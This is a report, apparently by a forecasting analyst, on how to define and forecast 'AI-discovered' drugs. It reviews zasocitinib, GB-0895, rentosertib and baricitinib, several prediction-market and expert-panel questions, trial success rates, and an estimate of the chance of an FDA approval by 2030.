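Zasocitinib will probably be the first of these new drugs to get a regulatory decision. It is a once-daily pill for plaque psoriasis that blocks TYK2, an enzyme that passes on inflammatory signals. Nimbus Therapeutics and the software company Schrödinger began the project around 2016, and Takeda now owns the drug. The FDA has started a priority review and should decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). In a direct comparison, 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, against 14% on Sotyktu, an approved drug with the same target.

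If the FDA approves zasocitinib, many headlines will announce the first AI-designed drug. *Advancing therapeutic frontiers*, a review of treatments for ulcerative colitis, already calls it "AI-designed". Its developers, however, credit "computational physics-based predictions" in their discovery paper's abstract, which Proteopedia reproduces. Schrödinger's *Computationally-guided, structure-based drug design strategy* (2024) describes the work on TYK2, the drug's target, as the first large-scale use of free energy perturbation in drug discovery.

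This method predicts which of two similar molecules will bind a protein more tightly. The computer simulates the atoms of the first molecule and gradually turns it into the second, once inside the protein and once in water. It calculates the change in free energy, ΔG, each time and subtracts:

ΔΔG = ΔG(in the protein) − ΔG(in water)

If the result is negative, the second molecule should bind more tightly. At room temperature, every 1.4 kilocalories per mole corresponds to a tenfold difference in binding. Chemists can compare many candidates on a computer and make only those predicted to bind most tightly. The predictions come from equations for the forces between atoms, whereas a machine-learning model finds patterns in earlier examples.

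Someone who cares only about results might not mind the difference, because in both cases software predicts which molecules will work and saves months in the laboratory. The FDA's description of AI might cover free energy perturbation, since it includes machines that "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for goals that people set. But under a definition that broad, the first "AI-discovered drug" might be decades old. Chemists used computer models of a protein to design dorzolamide, a glaucoma drug that went on sale in the mid-1990s.

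Schrödinger also distinguishes simulation from AI. In the *SDGR Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), chief executive Ramy Farid told investors that AI models need large amounts of physics-based simulation data for training. This is good evidence because investors like AI, so the company could have gained by calling its simulations AI. A resolver should give such a statement more weight than a passing adjective in a review article.

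People chose the target, TYK2, so it doesn't support the case for AI either. IntuitionLabs describes TYK2 as already validated when the project began, which slightly understates Nimbus's achievement. Genetic studies had pointed to TYK2, but Sotyktu, another drug that targets it, won approval only in 2022, about six years after Nimbus started.

### An engineered antibody and an old arthritis drug

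GB-0895 is a long-acting antibody for severe asthma from the American company Generate:Biomedicines. It blocks TSLP, a protein that sets off inflammation in the airways. The target was already known, because tezepelumab, another antibody against TSLP, has been on the market since 2021. AI's contribution was to the antibody itself. IntuitionLabs dates the start of the drug's first Phase III trial to December 3, 2025, and Generate:Biomedicines planned to test it in about 1,600 adults and adolescents.

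Generate says that it "engineered" GB-0895 with AI. That could mean that a model generated the sequence of the region that binds TSLP, or that it improved an antibody the company already had. Developers often start from an existing antibody, and changing a few of its amino acids can greatly alter how tightly it binds or how long it stays in the blood. The difference between designing an antibody and optimizing one is a matter of degree, and one disputed forecasting market has already resolved on the basis of GB-0895.

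Well-informed people could name three different drugs as the first AI drug in Phase III. Zasocitinib was ahead of both GB-0895 and rentosertib, and GB-0895 started Phase III nine months before rentosertib. Even so, an IntuitionLabs report in mid-July 2026 called rentosertib the furthest-advanced case, and another of its reports two weeks later noted GB-0895's earlier start.

Baricitinib could count as AI-discovered if new uses for existing drugs qualify. Eli Lilly had sold this pill for rheumatoid arthritis in the United States since 2018. In early February 2020, scientists at the London company BenevolentAI looked for approved drugs that might help against the new coronavirus by searching a knowledge graph, a network of facts that software had partly extracted from scientific papers. They suggested baricitinib because it calms inflammation and might also make it harder for the virus to enter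 cells. In one large trial, 8% of hospitalized patients who took it died within 28 days, compared with 13% of those on placebo. The FDA authorized it for emergency use in November 2020 and fully approved it for certain hospitalized adults in May 2022.

Baricitinib went from being suggested as a COVID-19 treatment to full approval in about 27 months, far less than a new molecule usually takes. There is a case for giving AI credit, because the AI-assisted search came first and its prediction was public before the trials. But doctors were already trying other anti-inflammatory drugs on COVID-19 patients, including some that worked the same way as baricitinib, so someone would probably have tested it anyway.

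Axios wrote in July 2026 that AI had not yet discovered an FDA-approved drug. That was right if discovery means finding a new molecule, but if finding a new use for an existing drug also counts, AI could fairly be said to have done it four years earlier.

### Manifold's rule for 2030

Manifold's *How many AI-generated drugs will be approved by the FDA* uses a strict definition. It asks for the number of approvals by the end of 2030, and a drug has to meet three conditions:

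- AI or machine-learning models carried out a significant part of the discovery or design.
- A scientific publication, official press release or FDA submission says so explicitly.
- AI had a causal influence on the final molecular structure, beyond "post-hoc optimization or analysis".

The market therefore excludes drugs for which AI only chose the target. It also excludes drugs from existing chemical libraries if AI played no generative role, and drugs from before 2010 that AI only optimized. Emergency authorizations don't count, and new uses for AI-designed drugs that the FDA has already approved don't either.

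The third condition is good because it concerns something specific, the origin of the molecule's structure. The other two are weaker because "significant" has no threshold and the drug's maker can satisfy the second condition by issuing a press release. The exception for optimization is also hard to apply to a drug like GB-0895.

The table compares this strict definition with two looser ones. Under the middle definition, AI must have chosen the target of a new drug or substantially shaped its molecule, and optimizing the molecule can count. Under the broad definition, AI need only have helped find the drug or a new use for it. A drug does not qualify under any of the three if AI only helped run a trial.

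| Drug | Status in December 2026 | Strict | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib | Phase III | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GB-0895 | Phase III | Depends on whether AI designed or only optimized it | Yes | Yes |
| Zasocitinib | FDA decision due mid-March 2027 | No, unless physics simulation counts as AI | No, unless physics simulation counts as AI | No, unless physics simulation counts as AI |
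| Baricitinib for COVID-19 | Approved May 2022 | No | No | Yes |

The website that counts diseases cured by AI has an even stricter rule, which requires AI to supply both the target and the molecule. Of these four drugs, only rentosertib qualifies.

The unclear entry for GB-0895 could matter a great deal to Manifold's traders. Past drugs took an average of 4.6 years from the start of Phase III to approval. At that pace, GB-0895 would be approved in mid-2030, before the deadline, and rentosertib in spring 2031, after it. Rentosertib's trial is fairly small and could finish faster than average, but a Beijing hospital leads it, and approval by China's regulator alone would not count.

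Prices from July 2025 or a little earlier gave a 21% chance of no approvals and a 47% chance of one to five. They also implied an average of 16, mostly because the four highest ranges, from 11–20 up to more than 100, were each priced at 5%. The FDA approves only about 50 new drugs a year and there was little trading, so those four equal prices probably reflect a lack of interest more than a belief that 100 AI-designed drugs could arrive by 2030. The 79% chance of at least one approval is more useful, though it partly measures what traders expected the resolver to accept.

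### Why the published counts differ

Counts of AI drugs in trials have the same problem on a larger scale. IntuitionLabs reports an analysis from the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology that found 117 "AI-enabled" drug candidates from 63 companies. Sixty had completed Phase I and eight had completed Phase II. Another tracker, Medspark, counted more than 173 "AI-designed" programs in early 2026.

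The count of "AI-designed" drugs is higher than the count of "AI-enabled" drugs, which is strange because "AI-designed" suggests that AI produced the molecule, while "AI-enabled" could cover any drug that AI helped along. Apparently each counter applies its own rules, and nobody can compare the totals without checking the drugs one by one. IntuitionLabs includes a drug if its company credits AI with much of the work on the target or molecule in a press release, official filing or scientific paper.

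According to IntuitionLabs, an older analysis, published in *Drug Discovery Today* in 2024, counted AI-discovered molecules and AI-discovered targets separately. Of 6,147 drugs in clinical development, 67 (about 1%) had AI-discovered molecules and 24 (0.4%) had AI-discovered targets. A rule that required both would have excluded nearly two-thirds of the 67, even if all 24 drugs with AI-discovered targets also had AI-discovered molecules.

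The choice of count also changes how fast the field seems to grow. By Medspark's count, the number of programs has risen about sevenfold from roughly two dozen in late 2023. The increase from the 67 molecules in the 2024 analysis to the 117 candidates in the 2026 one would be only 75%. Neither comparison is reliable. The 117 includes every candidate that ever entered trials, while the 67 were still in development, so the 2026 total could include abandoned drugs that the 2024 total left out.

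Predictions of how many AI-discovered drugs will be approved depend on which count is used. At the usual 6.7% success rate from Phase I to approval, 173 programs would yield about 12 approved drugs, 117 would yield about eight, and 24 would yield fewer than two. Expert forecasts of how much money AI drugs will earn depend on the same choice.

The choice of definition can also distort success rates. The 2024 analysis found that 80% to 90% of AI-discovered molecules succeeded in Phase I, well above the usual rate, but only about 40% succeeded in Phase II, which is close to normal. Including old drugs will tend to raise the Phase I figure, because people have already taken those drugs safely. Including drugs against proven targets will tend to raise the Phase II figure, because blocking those targets is already known to help patients. Only drugs with new targets, which are the most likely to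 fail, test whether AI is better than people at identifying what drives a disease.

### Wording the attribution clause

Ideally, an attribution clause would ask whether the drug would exist without AI. That is what most people want to know, but a resolver can't observe it. The baricitinib case shows how quickly the question turns into guesswork. It is more practical to ask what the software produced and what happened to its output. A clause for a question about new drugs could read:

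A drug counts as AI-discovered if a machine-learning system proposed its final structure, or proposed the structure that chemists refined into it. For an antibody, the system must have proposed most of the differences between the drug and any antibody the developers started with. Physics simulation alone does not count as machine learning. Using AI only to choose the target, find a new use for an existing drug or run trials is not enough. The evidence must be a scientific paper, patent or regulatory filing that was public before the first Phase III results, and it must name the system and explain what people gave it, what it proposed and what they changed. Three medicinal chemists with no financial interest in an AI drug company, appointed before forecasting opens, decide by majority vote whether the drug counts, and it does not count if the evidence is insufficient.

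This detail is needed because the label is worth so much. Insilico raised HK$2.28 billion when it listed its shares in December 2025. Three months later, Eli Lilly agreed to pay it up to $2.75 billion, including $115 million upfront, for drugs it develops with AI. A company in that position has good reason to describe its software's role generously, and so do its partners. The hospital that led rentosertib's Phase IIa trial calls the drug the "world's first AI-discovered drug" in PUMCH's *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*. Yet in January 2020, more than three years before that trial, the British company Exscientia and its Japanese partner had announced human tests of DSP-1181, which the press described as a first for AI-designed medicine.

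DSP-1181 also shows why the evidence that a drug is AI-discovered should date from before its Phase III results, when those results can't have influenced it. The drug's developers abandoned it after it failed to meet their criteria in an early trial. If companies could label drugs afterward, they might call the successes AI-discovered and leave the label off the failures, which would make AI's record look better than it is.

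A patent gives a molecule's exact structure and a date, which helps show that the molecule is new. But U.S. law allows only people to be inventors, so AI's absence from the list of inventors is not evidence that it played a small part. A company may also play down its software in a patent and praise it in a press release about the same drug. When the patent and press release conflict, the panel should ask for the design records, such as the program's dated output and the list of molecules that chemists made from it.

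Under this clause, rentosertib would count, because Ren and colleagues describe the inputs, the generated molecules and the later optimization. They work for Insilico, but other chemists can check a detailed account much more easily than a bare claim of AI discovery. Zasocitinib and baricitinib would not count, based on the published descriptions of their design. GB-0895 would count if, before the Phase III results came out, Generate published any starting antibody and showed that AI had proposed most of the changes.

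The clause will wrongly exclude some drugs because companies keep many design methods secret, and some won't disclose them just to have a drug counted in a forecasting question. The resulting count is therefore a minimum, which is easier to interpret than a total inflated by press releases.

It also doesn't count an AI-chosen target, even though finding new targets may be AI's most valuable contribution. The simplest remedy is to ask separately whether AI found the target. The evidence would be a dated ranking that put the target near the top and a search showing that nobody had previously proposed treating the same disease through it. TNIK would probably pass as a target for IPF. A drug could then count for its molecule, its target or both, and readers who wanted the strictest definition could select only the drugs that count for both.

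## Writing and forecasting questions about AI-discovered drugs

After deciding which drugs count as AI-discovered, a question writer has to choose which step on the way to patients to ask about. A question about an early step resolves sooner, but most drugs that pass that step will still fail. Forecasters have already addressed most of the steps, from the first application for human trials to the sales of approved drugs.

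### From the first application to Phase III

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the FDA accept an Investigational New Drug (IND) application...* (2025) concerns a novel drug whose preclinical evidence comes solely from computer studies, with no tests on cells or animals. The crowd's final forecast was a 9% chance of acceptance by the end of 2035.

This question could resolve yes if the FDA announced that it had approved such an application or published a rule change that allowed them. The public might not learn of an approval, because the FDA generally keeps INDs confidential and lets a trial go ahead by not objecting. The rule change had arguably happened before the question opened. According to the FDA's *Roadmap to Reducing Animal Testing in Preclinical Safety Studies*, a law passed in late 2022 explicitly lets companies support an IND with alternatives to animal tests, including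 computer models. RAND's background text says that applications still need laboratory or animal tests, so its forecasters probably assumed that the law was not enough, but a resolver in 2036 might disagree. RAND left the question unscored and closed it after about three weeks, so forecasters had little reason to work through these problems.

The FDA has since moved partway in this direction. Its *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026) reports that the agency has dropped unnecessary six-month primate studies for one class of antibodies and can accept other evidence in place of cancer-risk studies that use more than 1,000 animals per product. But the word "solely" in RAND's question also rules out tests on cells, and a company has little reason to skip those, because they cost much less than a clinical trial and a bad result can save the company from running one. The question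 could therefore resolve no even if AI designed every new drug. An IND with no animal studies would be a better early indicator.

Ordinary trial applications are common enough to count. The Swiss drug company Roche posed Good Judgment Open's *Between 9 February 2026 and 29 May 2026, how many of the...* (2026), which names four companies known for using AI: Absci, Insilico Medicine, Isomorphic Labs and Recursion. Forecasters had to predict how many would announce a first trial application for a novel drug in the United States, China, Australia or Hong Kong. On opening day the crowd gave 35% to none, 50% to one, 12% to two and 3% to three. All five answers had stood at 20% a day earlier, so these odds came from the first few forecasters.

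Roche's question counts companies, so a firm that filed five applications would add only one to the total. It also has no attribution clause, so any novel drug from the four companies qualifies, whether or not AI was involved. This makes the question easy to resolve and probably does little harm over less than four months. It would do harm over ten years, because ordinary drug companies will use the same software and AI companies can buy drugs from others. The question's list of countries also excludes Britain, so an application that London-based Isomorphic filed only there would not count.

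Manifold's question *Will a drug designed with significant contribution from an AlphaFold-like system pass...* covers Phase I. AlphaFold is Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. The market's probability rose from 19% in July 2025 to 68% in mid-December. The question resolved yes because of GB-0895, though traders could reasonably dispute that decision.

Roche also asked about Phase III. Good Judgment Open's *As of 30 September 2025, how many novel drug candidates will Insilico...* (2025) drew 101 forecasters, who ended with 95% on zero, the correct answer. The question was easy because Insilico had announced rentosertib's Phase II trials in July 2023, and successful drugs spend an average of 3.6 years in that phase, so a typical drug would have moved on to Phase III in early 2027. Rentosertib took about 3.2 years, which is five months faster than average but far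 short of a tenfold speed-up.

The forecasters were also lucky with the wording, which requires a "US FDA-registered" trial. Insilico Medicine gives two registration numbers for rentosertib's Phase III trial, one Chinese and one from ClinicalTrials.gov, the U.S. registry run by the National Institutes of Health. That registry lists trials worldwide, including many that the FDA has never reviewed. If the trial had started a year earlier, the resolver would have had to decide whether a ClinicalTrials.gov listing counted as FDA registration. The question's author could have avoided this by requiring a trial under an active IND, or by accepting a Phase III trial in any country.

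### Approval

Manifold's *Will an AI-designed drug get FDA approval by the end of 2025?* required "non-human agents" to do a significant part of the design. New uses for old drugs didn't count, but the AI didn't have to be generative. In 2024 one trader asked what "AI-designed" meant, and guessed that researchers would claim the credit even if an algorithm had done all the work. Companies have since had strong financial reasons to give AI the credit instead.

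The probability on Manifold fell from 30% in January 2025 to 14% in July and 9% in mid-December, and no qualifying drug arrived.

Most of the fall came from there being less time left for an approval, rather than from growing pessimism about AI. Suppose the 30% was right and an approval was equally likely in every month of the year. If none had come by the end of June, the chance of one in the second half would be 1 − √0.7 = 16%, close to the actual July price. By mid-December it would be less than 2%, so the last price was too high. With only 36 traders and a small profit to make in play money, nobody had much reason to correct it. Some may also have feared that whoever resolved the question would interpret its criteria generously and count a doubtful case as an approval.

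The starting price was also too high. The FDA usually takes 8 to 12 months to check and review an application, so a drug approved by December would normally have been submitted by early spring. The application for zasocitinib, the closest candidate, did not reach the FDA until 2026. Anyone writing or answering a question with a one-year deadline for approval should start by listing the drugs the FDA is already reviewing.

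Real-money markets have started to offer similar questions. Michigan Public's *Kalshi and Polymarket bets on clinical trials criticized as 'ghastly'* reported in August 2026 that Kalshi, a U.S. exchange for bets on events, was taking wagers on the approval of a weight-loss drug and a breast cancer treatment, and that Polymarket, its main rival, had markets on cancer treatments. These bets were on particular medicines and had no clause about whether AI discovered them. The law firm Steptoe explains in *Prediction Markets Meet Pharma* that each Kalshi contract resolves from a public document named in advance, such as an FDA approval letter or the main result that a trial's sponsor registered on ClinicalTrials.gov. A data company, AppliedXL, sets the rules for reading the document before trading begins.

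This method would suit AI drugs well. Traders could bet only on whether the FDA will approve zasocitinib by a certain date, and a panel could separately decide whether the drug is AI-discovered. Traders who know about psoriasis would then not have to guess how someone will define AI. However, people inside drug companies know trial results before the public does. Kalshi bans trading on such information and promises to watch for it, but critics doubt that a market on patients' treatments is a good idea. The blog Live in the Future also raises the possibility that prices will simply repeat the approval rates of past drugs, in which case the market would add no new information.

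### The LEAP panel's forecast of sales

The most thorough forecast concerns what happens after approval. It comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which the Forecasting Research Institute asks a fixed group of people about AI every month or so. For LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the institute collected answers between August 18 and September 15, 2025, from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. They were chosen for their knowledge of AI and its effects, so most had probably never worked on a drug.

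The institute asked what percentage of sales of recently approved U.S. drugs would come from AI-discovered drugs and products derived from them. Each panelist gave a median, meaning a figure that the true one was equally likely to fall above or below, along with a 25th and a 75th percentile. The middle answers were:

| Year | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.6% | Similar to experts | Similar to experts |
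| 2030 | 5% | Similar to experts | Similar to experts |
| 2040 | 25% | 45% | 15% |

The individual forecasts behind these figures varied widely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that a quarter of the experts expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in most of the revenue in 2040, while another quarter expected less than 10%. The superforecasters together gave a 25% chance that this share of revenue would exceed 70%. Their optimism here is unusual, because on most of LEAP's questions they expect slightly less from AI than the experts do.

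"Recently approved" covers drugs approved in the year in question or the year before. The FDA approved 55 new drugs in 2023 and 50 in 2024. At that rate, each forecast covers roughly 100 drugs, and a drug with average sales would make up about 1% of their total sales. The experts' forecast of 5% for 2030 is therefore equivalent to five average-selling drugs approved in 2029 or 2030.

Someone who thinks there will probably be no AI-discovered drug among the roughly 100 should give a median forecast of exactly zero for 2027. At least half the experts gave 1.6% or more, which, taken literally, means they thought the FDA would more likely than not approve an AI-discovered drug in 2026 or 2027. Some may have believed this, perhaps with zasocitinib in mind. Others may have given something closer to an average, which even a small chance of large sales would raise above zero. The institute could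 have separated these groups by first asking for the probability that the share would be above zero.

### What the panelists disagreed about

LEAP published its panelists' reasons, and their most important disagreement was over which drugs count. To count, a drug must come from "significant use of AI techniques" in a process that would probably not have happened without AI capabilities from after 2022. A strict reading excludes nearly every drug now in late trials. Nimbus and Schrödinger began work on zasocitinib around 2016, and rentosertib was already in Phase II by mid-2023, so Insilico must have designed it before the newer AI existed. A drug designed with 2023's AI that entered trials in 2024 would, at the average pace, win approval around 2034. On this reading, the right answer for both 2027 and 2030 is close to zero.

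Most panelists with high forecasts read the term broadly. The question's background material quoted a count by the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), and one panelist inferred from this that older machine-learning methods must qualify. The inference was fair, because every drug in that count had entered trials by the end of 2023. An earlier BCG analysis, *AI Drug Discovery*, even treats selective TYK2 inhibitors, the class that includes zasocitinib, as AI-derived. Panelists with low forecasts wondered whether simple statistical methods would qualify. So some of the gap between high and low forecasts comes from different readings of the term.

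The procedure for resolving the question is looser than the definition. The institute's staff will go through the FDA's list of new drugs and check whether the company's account of each drug's discovery mentions at least one significant use of AI. If they can't decide with confidence, at least five outside experts will vote. Mentioning AI is easier than showing that a drug would not exist without AI from after 2022, so a forecaster who expected the staff to follow this procedure should have given a much higher number than one who expected them to enforce the definition.

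The panelists also disagreed about how much time AI would save. Those with high forecasts expected it to shorten the cycle of designing, making and testing molecules, and perhaps to simplify trials through simulation. Others answered that the path through the FDA takes about ten years. For 2027 and 2030, the second group's argument is stronger, because faster design cannot help a drug that is already in trials. One panelist in that group added that no AI-discovered drug seemed to have started Phase III, which was true in September 2025 only if zasocitinib didn't count as AI-discovered.

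For 2040, the optimists expected AI to be a standard tool in every laboratory, while the skeptics thought drug companies would be slow to change. But a drug that reaches the market in 2040 will, at today's pace, have entered trials around 2029, and chemists will have designed it a few years earlier. The forecast therefore depends largely on how drug companies work now and for the next two or three years. If they already use AI in most projects, and the institute's staff accept a company's word for it, even 45% looks low. The share would be below 10% only if the staff enforced the definition strictly or AI-discovered drugs kept failing in trials.

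Panelists also disagreed about sales. A few drugs earn most of the money, so a single AI-discovered blockbuster could lift AI's share of sales far above its share of approvals. Some panelists thought instead that AI would mainly produce treatments for rare diseases, which might sell little even if they helped many patients with no other option. Panelists also split over politics, with some expecting the Trump administration to loosen the FDA's rules and others expecting it to disrupt the agency's work. The FDA's move to one pivotal trial is some evidence of looser rules, and its voucher program has stalled, which suggests disruption.

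BioPharm International's *CPHI Annual Report Predicts AI Transformation of All Drug Development Processes* describes a 2023 poll of the drug industry that used looser wording than LEAP. Respondents expected more than 52% of the new drugs approved by 2030 to have been "discovered or developed using AI", ten times LEAP's figure for the same year. "Developed" could cover software that picks trial sites, so the two forecasts may not conflict. In the same poll, 20% wrongly thought that the FDA could approve the first fully AI-discovered and AI-developed therapy in under two years.

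LEAP has begun to repeat some of its questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the first update, on AI's effect on society by 2040. The drug question should be repeated too, because the panel answered it before GB-0895 and rentosertib entered Phase III and before zasocitinib reached the FDA. The repeated question should state which of these three drugs count as AI-discovered.

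### How AI drugs have done in trials

Whether AI drugs succeed more often than others matters to all these forecasts. The main evidence is BCG's 2024 analysis, which Meier, Markey and van Langen describe in *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?* as a first look at the pipelines of biotech companies built around AI. Of 24 AI-discovered molecules that had completed Phase I, 21 passed, or 87.5%. With so few drugs, the true rate could plausibly be from about 68% to 97%, but even the bottom of that range is well above the industry-wide rate of 47.3%.

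The Phase II success rate of about 40% is close to normal according to BCG, but better than the 28% that Chancellor found for 2014–2023. Few AI drugs have completed Phase II. If the total is only eight, as in the 2026 oncology meeting's count, a different result for one drug would change the rate by 12.5 percentage points.

Later evidence gives no reason to expect an advantage in Phase II. IntuitionLabs quotes the 2025 paper on rentosertib's trial, which says that AI-discovered drugs have failed in Phase II about as often as others. Insilico's scientists helped to write that paper and had an incentive to report an advantage if they had seen one. Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) adds that Recursion shelved three of its drugs in May 2025 to cut costs after a merger. Analysts who exclude such cuts as business decisions will get a higher success rate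 than those who count them as failures, though companies rarely cut the drugs they believe in most.

ProMarket, an economics publication at the University of Chicago, reports BCG's estimate that AI raises a drug's chance of getting from Phase I to the market from about 5–10% to 9–18%. BCG assumed ordinary success rates in Phase III because no AI drug had a record there. This report's figures give a similar result. Raising the Phase I success rate from the usual 47.3% to 87.5%, with the other stages unchanged, raises the overall chance from 6.7% to 12.4%. All of that gain comes from the earliest and cheapest phase, so the increase doesn't show that AI is better at finding drugs that work.

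### The chance of an approval by the end of 2030

These rates can be turned into a forecast. The question is whether the FDA will approve at least one AI-discovered drug between December 2026 and the end of 2030. If drug i has a probability pᵢ of approval in time, and the drugs succeed or fail independently, then

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

Each pᵢ is the chance of passing all the remaining stages multiplied by the chance of doing so before the deadline.

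Three drugs are far enough along to forecast separately. Zasocitinib needs only the FDA's decision, due in March 2027. HCPLive's *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?* (2026) reports nearly 3,000 people in the drug's Phase III program. The usual approval rate at this stage is 91.8%, and if the FDA rejects the drug, Takeda would still have more than three years to try again.

GB-0895 and rentosertib each have a 0.55 × 0.918 = 50% chance of passing both Phase III and the review. These two stages take 4.6 years on average. If the time is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15 months, GB-0895 has a 65% chance of finishing in time, because its trial starts 5.1 years before the deadline. Rentosertib has 4.3 years and a 40% chance. Halving rentosertib's 40% to 20% allows for the risk that the FDA will want more evidence than a trial led from Beijing.

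The forecast has to estimate the other candidates from a count. The 2026 oncology meeting's figures were 117 "AI-enabled" candidates, of which 60 had completed Phase I and eight had completed Phase II. If 87.5% of the 60 passed, about 52 went on, and subtracting the eight leaves about 44 in Phase II or waiting for it. A drug that finished Phase II today would, on average, win approval in mid-2031. Only unusually fast drugs will be approved in time, such as cancer drugs that the FDA approves on Phase II results. The calculation uses a guess that 5% of the drugs that eventually succeed will be that fast. Drugs still in Phase I have essentially no chance of approval in time.

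| Drugs in December 2026 | Chance of passing the remaining stages | Chance of being in time | Chance of approval by end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib, under FDA review | 92% | About 100% | 92% |
| GB-0895, in Phase III | 50% | 65% | 33% |
| Rentosertib, in Phase III | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 44 others, in or awaiting Phase II | 14% each | 5% each | 0.7% each, 27% for at least one |
| 57 others, in Phase I | 12% each | About 0% | About 0% |

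The choice of which drugs count as AI-discovered affects the forecast more than any plausible change to the success rates would. Under the middle definition from the previous section, GB-0895, rentosertib and the 44 others qualify, and the chance of at least one approval is 1 − 0.67 × 0.90 × 0.73 = 56%. If physics simulation counts as AI, zasocitinib also qualifies and the chance rises to 96%. A strict resolver might reject GB-0895 as optimized rather than discovered by AI and accept only half of the 44, which would lower the chance to 23%.

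GB-0895 acts on a target that an existing drug has already validated, so its chance of success in Phase III is probably better than average. Raising that chance from 55% to 75% takes the middle figure from 56% to 64%. The middle figure would instead drop to 40% if none of the 44 is fast enough, and rise to 68% if 10% are. Assuming the drugs' outcomes are independent probably makes the estimate a little too high, because they all depend on the same regulator and a slowdown there would delay them together.

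The biggest uncertainty in this forecast is how many other AI drugs are already in late trials, so finding that number is the best first step toward improving it. Delphi Digital, an investment research firm, expected 15 to 20 AI-designed drugs to reach pivotal trials during 2026. That is hard to reconcile with a count of only eight that had completed Phase II, unless the two counts use very different definitions or many of the trials are for cancer drugs that can skip a separate Phase III. If even five more drugs had entered Phase III at the same time as rentosertib, each with a 20% chance of timely approval, the middle figure would be 86%.

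In July 2025, Manifold's strict market implied a 79% chance, far above the calculation's 23%, or 48% if GB-0895 qualifies. The market had only seven traders, so the calculation is the better guide, though it relies on past trial speeds and would be wrong if those changed. On another Manifold market, about an AI-developed cure by 2030, one trader objected that the molecule would already need to exist because trials take so long. Another replied that AI should have changed the world so much by 2030 that years-long approvals would be a surprise. This is also the main disagreement between Amodei and his critics, and a well-chosen question could help settle it.

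### First approvals, counts and sales shares

A question about the first approval of an AI-discovered drug is the easiest to understand, but its answer depends on a single drug. If the FDA approves zasocitinib in March, the answer will depend only on whether physics simulation counts as AI. After the first approval, the question can't track further progress, however many drugs follow.

A count remains useful after the first approval, and one doubtful drug changes the result by only one. It can also reveal a change in speed, whereas a first-approval question would resolve yes at either the ordinary pace or a faster one. At the ordinary pace, the table implies fewer than one approval on average by the end of 2030 under the middle definition. If trials and reviews took half as long from now on, a drug midway through Phase II would need about 3.2 years to reach the market. Most of the 44 would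 then have time, and about five or six could win approval. A result of zero to two would therefore fit the ordinary pace, and six or more would be good evidence of a change, although the resolver would still have to ask whether AI or the FDA had caused it.

Sales shares give more weight to drugs that many people use, and they correct for years in which the FDA approves unusually many drugs. But sales are a poor measure of medical progress, since a cheap cure that patients take once could earn less than a mediocre pill that they take for life. One blockbuster can also outweigh several ordinary successes. Murphy and colleagues gave panelists industry figures showing that drugs earn an average of $600 million in their third year but a median of only $260 million. Sales of new drugs also start slowly, reaching 20% of their eventual peak in the first year and 41% in the second, which is about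 when LEAP's window closes. A drug approved in January will therefore count for much more than an equally good one approved in November.

The forecasts of sales share and of drug approvals also disagree. The experts forecast that AI-discovered drugs would make up 5% of sales in 2030, which would take about five average drugs approved in just two years. The table implies fewer than two approvals by then, even counting zasocitinib. Either the experts used a very broad definition of "AI-discovered", or they expected a blockbuster or much faster trials. Asking the same people to forecast both the number of drugs and their share of sales would show which.

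For someone testing Amodei's claim, a count is the most useful of the three, provided that the arguments about definition take place first:

> How many new drugs that meet the attached definition of "AI-discovered" will the FDA approve from January 1, 2027, to December 31, 2030? Emergency authorizations and new uses for drugs already on sale do not count. Before forecasting opens, the panel decides whether each candidate known to be in Phase III or under FDA review meets the definition. It publishes these decisions, which are final. It decides on every later candidate before the candidate's Phase III results appear.

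Forecasters could then look up whether zasocitinib and GB-0895 count as AI-discovered and concentrate on predicting whether the drugs will work. The panel would have to publish its first list before the FDA's decision in March 2027, because after that everyone would know which classification would make headlines.

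## Deciding whether AI made a discovery

A resolver can settle a question about drug approvals by checking the FDA's decisions, which come out on a known date. No agency approves discoveries, so the resolver has to judge whether a finding is true, how much of it came from AI, and whether it matters. Checking Amodei's argument requires such judgments, because he expects AI to produce tools as important as CRISPR within a few years.

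The importance of a discovery can take decades to become clear, as it did with CRISPR. Japanese researchers described the odd repeated DNA behind it in 1987. Biologists turned it into an editing tool 25 years later, and that work won the Nobel Prize only in 2020. Credit was hard to assign even without AI, and universities fought over the patents for years.

### Four tests of credit

Question writers mostly rely on four tests, often together. One is whether the AI worked without detailed guidance. Ren and Khoja use this test in a forecast about number theory. They give an 85% chance that by the end of 2029 an AI will be able to write a paper good enough for today's *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, with "no detailed guidance relevant to the mathematics research" and at most $100,000 of computing. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, judges the quality.

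Naming the judge is sensible, but "detailed" doesn't specify how much guidance is too much. Choosing the problem is guidance, and so is reading 50 failed attempts and telling the system which one to continue. Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2035?* avoids the vagueness by allowing no human help while the system solves the problem. It also restricts training to "publicly available knowledge", so a model trained on any private data would not qualify even if it worked alone.

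Another test is whether the result would probably not exist without AI. One result from Google's AI Co-Scientist, a system that proposes hypotheses, fails this test. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), scientists have validated the system's ideas in three biomedical areas. In one of them, it correctly explained how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, but a team at Imperial College London had already worked this out and not yet published it.

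Usually nobody has an unpublished answer already worked out, so the resolver has to guess whether people would have found it without AI, as with baricitinib. Given enough time, people might have found almost anything, so the test needs a time limit, such as "people would not have found it within five years".

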